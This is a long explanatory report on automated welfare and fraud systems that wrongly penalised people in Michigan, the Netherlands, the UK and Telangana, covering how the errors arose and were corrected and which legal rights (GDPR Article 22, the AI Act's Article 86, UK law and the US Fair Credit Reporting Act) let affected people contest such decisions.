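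Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated 21 October 2026). Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* in September to exempt the payments from rules that could have reduced them. Without an exemption, Centrelink might have counted the compensation as income and cut recipients' benefits. Omni Bridgeway, which helped fund the appeal, gets A$35 million from the compensation. In August, a funder went to an appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

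### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Robodebt alleged that people had been overpaid. MiDAS went further and also produced findings that they had lied. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The opinion describes a process that could run with little human involvement:

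1. MiDAS compared a claimant's benefits with wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, the software spread them evenly over all 13.
2. If someone had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter, the software could flag her for fraud and send a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits.
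3. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 by post, the system recorded intentional fraud. Some answers had the same result, including "I needed the money", even if she also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. She then received notices demanding repayment, a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and interest of 1% a month.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

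Khadija Cole's case is an example of this averaging. The agency recorded that she had earned $733.45 and been overpaid $362 in each of 13 weeks in 2014. It demanded $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case does not establish that she was innocent. But the agency could not determine from wages averaged over a quarter what she earned in any one week, let alone that she lied about it.

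### Notices that did not arrive

MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so many of the people it flagged had stopped receiving benefits. The agency put questionnaires in their old online accounts and sent a general email that didn't mention fraud. It also sent letters to the last address it had. When the post office returned them, nobody updated the record, and MiDAS kept using the same address.

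The agency's first notice to Michelle Davison came back undelivered in November 2014. The next month she gave the agency her new address, a homeless shelter, but it never resent the questionnaire. David Vela told a radio programme that letters about his case had gone to the wrong address. According to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022), the state eventually claimed more than $25,000 from him and took money from his wages, and he worked 12-hour days to cope.

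Some people who failed to reply could have been reached. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. Even so, a missed message is poor evidence that someone lied to get benefits months or years earlier.

### How many fraud findings were wrong?

The state's best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the numbers behind it. The state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The final figures, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were lower:

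| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: also handled by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review: total | 62,784 | 70% |

A reversal meant that the state no longer accused the person of fraud. The state said that in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. The 93% is therefore the rate of false fraud findings in one batch, and doesn't show that 93% of the people owed nothing.

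The 44% is arguably as troubling as the 85%, because a person had taken part in these cases. Staff could follow the same decision rules as the software and work from the same averaged wages. When reviewers had finished about half of the staff-assisted cases, averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

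The computer's share of the decisions is also disputed. According to the state's 2017 figures, the computer decided 64% of the reviewed cases, but the federal court's opinion cites an agency estimate that only 14.8% of findings potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication". Both figures probably depend on how much staff involvement it takes for a case to no longer count as automated.

Michigan said it was refunding $20.8 million, and it dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). It had switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after claimants filed a federal lawsuit, *Zynda*. In the 2017 settlement, the state's unemployment agency agreed to mail fraud notices as well as email them, obtain wage figures that it could attribute to particular weeks, and not collect money while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment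 Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

### Who received damages in Michigan?

In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency wrongly demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and then returned his money.

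Bauserman's refund did not settle whether the state also owed him damages for taking his property without a fair hearing. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people can sue the state for damages over such violations of its constitution, unless another adequate remedy exists. Dissenting justices thought only the legislature should create a right to damages. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which received a judge's final approval in January 2024.

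Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people share the settlement money, and quotes their lawyer as saying that all of them would recover more than they had lost. Most of the roughly 40,000 people whom Michigan Public describes as wrongly accused get none of it. The settlement covers only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. State law required notice of a claim within six months, and many people had not discovered the accusation by then.

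In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, plaintiffs sought damages from officials and contractors. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let their claim about unfair procedure continue in 2019. The trial judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures were unconstitutional, but refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, because some people had received confusing notices and others none, and averaging had harmed only some of them. The judge thought that people ruled against solely for not returning a questionnaire might form a suitable group, but bankruptcies complicated the position of the plaintiffs who belonged to it.

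That left a few individual claims. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted two supervisors qualified immunity, which police officers also claim after wrongful arrests. Earlier cases clearly required a hearing before the state stopped someone's current benefits. But the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits, and the agency had sent them notices with a right of appeal before it took any money. No precedent clearly made that unlawful. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

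### Why successful appeals did not stop either system

People appealed only about 7% of the disputed Michigan findings. The state counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed. The rate was low partly because the system often failed to notify people, a fault that appeals might have exposed.

If the woman in the Robodebt example brought in her payslips, Centrelink would correct her debt. Where a debt was based on an average, the payslips would also show that the average was never good evidence of what anyone earned in a given week. But an official could easily attribute her success to the new evidence, and her case alone would look like a working process because the agency had asked for information and accepted it. Michigan gave a similar explanation in 2017, when it said that appeals often brought out facts the agency had not had before, which is sometimes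 true.

Both governments could also withdraw a claim against one person without giving up the method, as Australia did when it dropped Masterton's debt and Michigan did when it cancelled the findings against Bauserman. The person has little reason to refuse, but the withdrawal removes the simplest reason for a judge to rule on the calculation. Amato's claim for interest and Bauserman's claim for damages allowed their cases to continue after the original debts were gone.

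No one had to collect the lessons of separate rulings, either. Government Technology reports that in Michigan, appeal decisions and internal records obtained under freedom of information law suggested that some of the data was faulty, but officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with moving records from the old computer. The debts also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Some of that came from real fraud, and officials who saw the total rise had no obvious reason to suspect an error.

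An agency can look for such errors by recording why each appeal succeeds. In 2017, Michigan's reviewers sorted the reversals by cause and found that averaging had caused most of them. Doing the same with appeals in 2014 might have exposed the problem after a few hundred cases.

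## How were families wrongly treated as benefit cheats found and repaid?

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded back everything it had paid, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. These parents had less chance of winning an appeal than people in Australia or Michigan, because the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the full-repayment rule that was ruining them.

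### Why small mistakes led to huge debts

The tax office paid the benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share, officials could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90% of it, and a parent could prove only €700 of her €1,000 share. If officials had based the benefit on the €9,700 of costs she could document, she would have kept €8,730 and repaid €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

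From 2013 the tax office also ran group fraud investigations. A special team looked for childcare agencies that might be helping parents to cheat, and officials then treated the agencies' customers as suspects. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs by which the finance ministry now recognises such bias: officials stopped a benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, investigated with zero tolerance, didn't ask for a missing document, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

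If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, she couldn't get an ordinary payment plan. The tax office also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people with possible signs of fraud. People didn't know they were on it, so they couldn't contest their entries.

In 2013 the tax office also introduced a model that scored applications for the risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For part of the time it was in use, the model took account of whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It didn't show staff why an application had scored highly, so they had no specific doubt to check and could easily start from a general suspicion. DutchNews reports that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

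The model helps to explain which parents came under suspicion, but not why they had to repay so much. Parents were already repaying whole benefits years before the tax office introduced the model, and the group investigations started from a suspected agency rather than from the model. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents who made small mistakes. A proportionate rule would have made a missing €300 a small debt, although officials using the same model would still have discriminated.

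The compensation records can't be used to divide blame more exactly because, as the ministry explains, a parent can qualify on several grounds at once, and even one ground can have several causes.

A parliamentary committee found in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a role in making or applying the rules, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The committee said that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reports. A second inquiry, four years later, also looked at fraud policy more widely. It found that digital services and budget cuts had left people with less help to fill in forms, while stricter fraud laws had made the consequences of mistakes more serious, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds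 Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024).

### From one childminding agency to a parliamentary inquiry

In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of many customers of a childminding agency in Eindhoven at about the same time. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, noticed the pattern because she could compare their cases. A parent who saw only her own letter might have blamed a lost receipt. González Pérez challenged the decisions and complained to the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, who reported in August 2017 that officials had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families.

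Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, had reached a similar conclusion. In March 2017 she wrote a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary, or junior minister, responsible for compensating the parents.

Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the story in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers when the answers were incomplete. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully, including in the risk model. It later fined the office over the nationality data and the blacklist.

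That same month, Parliament appointed its own committee, which questioned witnesses under oath, including the prime minister, Mark Rutte. The committee published its findings, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), on 17 December. The whole government resigned a month later. It had already promised each affected family at least €30,000 (DutchNews, 2021).

Even after this, some officials and politicians used the word "fraud" loosely. Van Zutphen told the second inquiry that the government applied it to anyone who made a misstep, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

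### How the Dutch compensation scheme works

Parents go through up to five steps, the first four of which appear in Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report:

1. The parent applied, normally by the end of 2023.
2. The redress office made a quick first check. If it found that she was a victim, she received €30,000.
3. A caseworker then made a full assessment, going through the records for each year and listening to the parent's own account. The formula awards 25% of the amount she lost for material damage, and €500 for every half-year her problems lasted. For someone who lost €20,000 and had problems for ten years, these two items come to €15,000. Total compensation is never less than €30,000.
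4. If she disagreed with the result, she could object and then go to court.
5. If her losses were larger than the formula covers, she can claim for further damage.

By 31 December 2025 the office had received 69,577 applications and recognised 43,753 parents as victims. They had been awarded an average of about €40,400, and about 60% got no more than €30,000. The office had completed nearly all the full assessments, though 8,703 objections were still open.

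The first check was quick but missed many victims. Palmen told parliament in March 2026 that 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, had failed it and then passed the full assessment, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The full assessment gave officials more time and information, and parents more opportunity to tell their story. Only 92 parents had to file an objection to be recognised.

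The government had spent about €6.9 billion on the scheme by the end of 2025, out of a total budget of €11.3 billion. About €1.7 billion of the spending went on the €30,000 payments and the full assessments. Much of the rest went on other parts of the scheme, such as clearing debts, helping children and former partners, and administration.

Parents could ask a court to set a deadline when the redress office took too long. Judges did so 17,937 times, and the office missed 14,083 of these deadlines. It then had to pay penalties, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive. Palmen agreed and acknowledged that the system had not complied with the law.

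### Fixed sums or individual assessment?

More than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage by 1 June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims in total. Originally, a commission assessed each parent's actual losses. Palmen estimated that finishing this way would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government moved parents to two faster routes that use fixed sums. One is MijnHerstel, the state's online service. The other is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where staff work out the damage from each parent's own account.

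Fixed sums require less proof from parents and treat similar cases alike, but some losses will exceed them. In the summer of 2026 the government opened an individual calculation for parents with losses such as a failed business, a lost home or high medical costs. These parents have to show that the scandal plausibly caused the loss and how large the loss was. Many may no longer have papers for events ten or more years ago, and some were originally told to repay benefits because they lacked papers.

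Four in five parents choose SGH over MijnHerstel, the fixed-sum route, although MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may prefer to tell a person what happened, or may not trust a government website after their experience with the tax office. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years. Parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on a claim, according to a Trouw report cited by the MP Moinat (2026) in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

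The government wants to finish paying by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it looked likely to miss that date, and that Palmen said a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Members of parliament suggested helping people with simple claims first. Palmen replied that her department was already doing this.

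Quick decisions can also lead to payments to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had received €30,000 or more. It based this on seven sources and internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims.

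The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. If the tax office couldn't show that it had written to a parent before cancelling her benefit, the redress office could count this as a sign of unfair treatment. Records of sent mail found later might show that the tax office had written after all. Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She said the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to assess everyone again because this would delay the scheme and frighten parents who had been promised they could keep the money. The records therefore can't prove NRC's figure, but nobody can rule it out without a new assessment.

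Some losses can't be repaid. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal, though that figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home. Jürgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at the second inquiry, were still trying to get their children back in February 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Both daughters were home again by September 2026. That month, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of all the removals was on hold.

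### British families with no record of a flight home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it began using airline data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The software looked for people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. Someone who booked a flight and then cancelled could also seem to be abroad, because the data recorded passengers before they travelled.

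HMRC knew about such gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked whether the person was still on a British payroll, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff, for whom this check was too complicated. It moved the check to the end of the process but still suspended payments at the start. The period covered by the travel data also grew unintentionally from one year to five. Some of the families flagged had a child born after the supposed absence.

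HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October. For trips to most European countries, it told claimants to complete a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Independent reports that one woman lost the benefit after a five-day visit to France, where her husband had died. HMRC said staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, so having a person in the process gave families little protection.

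The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that the problem was first discovered in Northern Ireland, where hundreds of families had lost payments. Many people there fly out of a local airport and return through Dublin, then drive across a border with no passport checks. Parents in England soon reported the same problem, and members of parliament took up their complaints. Calls to HMRC from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. Total complaints about child benefit did not rise, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

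By the end of October HMRC had stopped opening new cases and begun checking payroll records for everyone whose payments it had suspended. It apologised, let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, and gave them four more weeks to reply. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that the new rules give families a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments.

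The auditors later counted what had happened to the 23,794 claims:

| Result by April 2026 | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed as ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still undecided | 628 | 3% |

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a summary of the investigation, mentions over 8,000 genuine claimants, but this leaves out the 5,327 people cleared by payroll records. When both groups are counted, about 59% of the suspensions were wrong, although HMRC had told the press that it believed most were correct.

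The true share could be higher or lower. Accepting people's word by phone may have let some ineligible claimants through. But HMRC also ended payments to anyone who didn't respond, so the ineligible group may include eligible families who never saw the form or found it too daunting to complete.

HMRC estimates that the first expansion still saved £60 million, which is a good reason to keep looking for people who have emigrated. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC took the small sum as one sign that the harm was limited, but it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it handled 50 cases a week, checked payroll records before opening each case, and used data on ferries and trains.

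### Other people's property in Telangana

In the British case, the travel records usually belonged to the right person but were incomplete. In Telangana, a state in southern India, poor families lost subsidised food because a computer system recorded them as owning other people's property. The system, Samagra Vedika, combines records from many government databases to judge whether people qualify for welfare. It reportedly attributed assets such as cars to the wrong people (Amnesty International, 2024). It may have wrongly linked people with similar names.

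Bismillah Bee's family had held a card for households below the poverty line since 2006. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, found that the state refused the family subsidised food because it wrongly identified them as car owners. Payslips can disprove a false Robodebt, but no ordinary document shows that a person has never owned a car. An official would have to find the registration and see that the car belongs to someone else.

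Telangana had cancelled about 1.9 million food cards. When the activist S.Q. Masood challenged the cancellations, the state's high court refused to hear the case. He then went to India's Supreme Court, which in 2022 ordered field checks of every card and said the state should have been more cautious, The News Minute reports.

The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that more than 15,000 people were wrongly denied food. That figure doesn't give an error rate for the cancelled cards, because one card can feed a whole household and the count includes only errors that somebody found. The journalists repeatedly filed information requests but learned almost nothing about how the system worked. Officials eventually showed one of them a rapid slide presentation and did not let her keep a copy.

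Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in the state's technology department, argued that Samagra Vedika was transparent, whereas visits by officials had been opaque and had led to corruption, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the investigation. Corrupt inspections could well have wrongly excluded people too. But a family can't check a computer's decision if the state won't explain which records the system used, and the journalists found no published evidence of the system's accuracy. A private company, Posidex Technologies, developed Samagra Vedika, and Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from companies makes them harder for outsiders to investigate.

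According to the journalists, the state knew about the errors but did not fix them. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the state was using the same technology to decide on applications for new food cards.

### Why Britain corrected its error faster

| Case | Early sign of the error | First broad correction | Time between them |
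|---|---|---|---|
| UK child benefit | Rising calls and press reports, autumn 2025 | Payroll checks for all suspended claims, October–November 2025 | Two to four weeks |
| Dutch childcare benefit | A lawyer's challenges, 2014 | Promise of €30,000 to each affected family, December 2020 | About six years |
| Telangana food cards | Cancellations from 2016 | Supreme Court order to recheck all cards, 2022 | About six years |

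HMRC flagged thousands of families within a few weeks, and many of them quickly contacted reporters, members of parliament or HMRC itself. No one had raised an alarm about the same faults between August and mid-September, when HMRC was opening only a few hundred cases a week. Dutch parents were accused over many years, and often felt ashamed or believed they had made a mistake. In Telangana, families who had lost subsidised food had little money to challenge the decision.

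HMRC also had payroll records available, which staff used to clear 5,327 claims without waiting for the families to send anything. Telangana's officials had to visit households, and the Dutch redress office had to reconstruct what happened to each family over several years.

HMRC could also admit what had gone wrong more easily, because it had dropped a check that worked in the pilot and could put it back. The Dutch government had to give up a rule it had defended in court for years, then reopen decisions going back to 2005.

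## Which legal rights to contest an automated decision work in practice?

People misidentified by automated systems usually get more help from older legal rights, such as seeing a file, correcting it or appealing to a tribunal, than from Europe's best-known protection against automated decisions. That protection applies only when no person has a real part in the decision. An organisation can therefore avoid it by showing that staff decided, which is what HMRC said had happened in each of its child benefit suspensions when it was criticised for them. The older rights apply whether a person or software decided, but people must learn of the error in time to use them.

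### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it applies only if there is a decision, software alone produced it, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them about as seriously. EU law forbids such a decision unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, they can normally give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

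The CJEU treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. That could help people who never find out about a decision, since a regulator can act without a complaint from them.

Most disputes are about the second condition. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the rule. Otherwise, an organisation could escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

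In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. Uber had to explain what its reviewers did, which helped the drivers because they had no way to find that out alone.

SCHUFA, a German credit information company, argued instead that its customers made the actual decisions. It had given a lender an unfavourable report on a woman the court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase some of it as incorrect, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The lender generally wouldn't have those details, so she could have been unable to get them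 from either company.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

Face searches often have the same structure, with one organisation producing a number and another acting on it. But to use the SCHUFA ruling, a misidentified person has to show how strongly the second organisation relied on the number, and her own case is weak evidence of that. She would need to know how often its staff rejected the software's suggestions, and the organisation holds those records, if anyone kept them.

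The case also took more than five years to reach a CJEU ruling. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The German court then still had to decide her case. SCHUFA argued that it had already erased the disputed score, but the CJEU answered the legal question anyway.

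A second ruling dealt with the trade secrets. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not explaining the assessment properly. The customer had to go back to court to enforce that decision, and the second court asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

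The CJEU ruled that the company must explain which of the customer's data it used, and how, clearly enough for the customer to challenge the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved. In Idaho, by contrast, people had to bring a constitutional case to overcome the same trade-secret objection after a formula cut their Medicaid support.

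Figures on how often people use Article 22 are scarce. In a 2022 review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and pieces of guidance on automated decisions. That is a small number for a law that had covered the whole EU for four years. The collection leaves out people who asked for a human review and got one without a dispute, so it can't show how often the right works.

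The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. The proposal would let a company use a solely automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. EU governments seemed reluctant. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop changes to the structure of Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

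### Why the AI Act's right to an explanation has no effect yet

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets a person ask an organisation to explain the main elements of a decision about her and the part an AI system played in it. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if they were not based solely on that output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text.

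Having an officer or benefits official make the final decision therefore doesn't by itself remove this right. The high-risk list includes remote face recognition and many uses of AI in law enforcement and in access to essential services, such as systems that decide who gets public benefits.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. EU or national law can make exceptions to this right, most likely for police forces. The Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt's income averaging, even though Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data.

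Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply to systems on the list until 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces this timetable as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that postponed parts of the Act but not Article 86. Until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect, according to a Commission presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The presentation was about the original proposal, but the final law postponed the same three sections.

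Some systems may stay outside the new law's obligations for longer. The law's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, says that if one unit of a model was lawfully in use before the relevant date, further units may be sold and used without additional obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. A shop could perhaps install an old model in 2028 and argue that it has no new obligations to customers. Public authorities also get a grace period, but theirs has a final deadline.

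The European consumer organisation BEUC warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without official guidelines, the right to explanation could become a formality. It wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. It also wants explanations to include enough detail for people to spot a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the responsible authority.

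In many countries it is not yet clear which authority that is. Member states were supposed to designate one by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from summer 2026, lists only five that had notified the Commission of a contact point and three more whose choice was not final.

### Britain's new rules

Britain replaced Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on almost any lawful ground. They have to tell the person about the decision and let them respond, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. The old prohibition still applies, with narrow exceptions, to decisions that use sensitive data, including face templates used to identify people.

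The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO had already called for active, not token, involvement in its guidance. Putting the test into law makes it harder to ignore, but the affected person still has to find out what the human did. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

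The rules give retailers an incentive to add a brief human check. A camera system that banned customers by itself would fall under the strict rule for sensitive data, but if a guard glances at the picture first, the retailer can argue that none of these rules apply.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data, whatever technology they use, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the final answer.

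Equality law can also be more useful than data protection law. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his account in 2021 after the company's face check repeatedly failed to recognise him. He claimed race discrimination in an employment tribunal, with funding from Britain's equality regulator, and received a settlement in 2024. Uber said its checks included robust human review, but a discrimination claim does not depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Such a claim can't help someone misidentified for reasons unconnected with race, sex or another protected characteristic.

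### The American right to dispute a record

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its strongest right to correct a record comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers, landlords and insurers. It works in these steps:

1. A business that turns someone down because of a report has to tell her so and name the company that supplied it.
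2. She can get a free copy and dispute anything that is inaccurate or incomplete.
3. The reporting company must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days.
4. It must correct or delete whatever it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

The last step puts the burden of proof on the company. If neither side can establish whether an old debt belongs to the misidentified person, the company has to remove it. Under Robodebt, the same uncertainty left the recipient with a debt. The right to removal also applies whether a computer or a clerk made the mistake.

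*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows what the law offers when many people have the same false entry. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer got his credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. It carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

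TransUnion's product compared only first and last names, although checking birth dates would have ruled out many of the matches. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy that did not mention the alert. It told him about the alert in a separate letter but did not explain how to dispute it.

He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had such alerts in their files and had received similar letters. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,000, about $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced this to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled, five to four, that most of them could not recover damages.

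To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete harm. The majority compared a false alert that nobody else has seen to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer, which harms nobody's reputation. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to businesses during the seven months the case covered, and these people could seek damages for the careless matching. The other 6,332, or 77%, could not, because there was no evidence that anybody outside the company had seen their alerts. The majority accepted that a risk of future harm can justify an order to stop a practice, but held that the risk alone does not justify damages. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters, because there was no evidence that the others had opened theirs.

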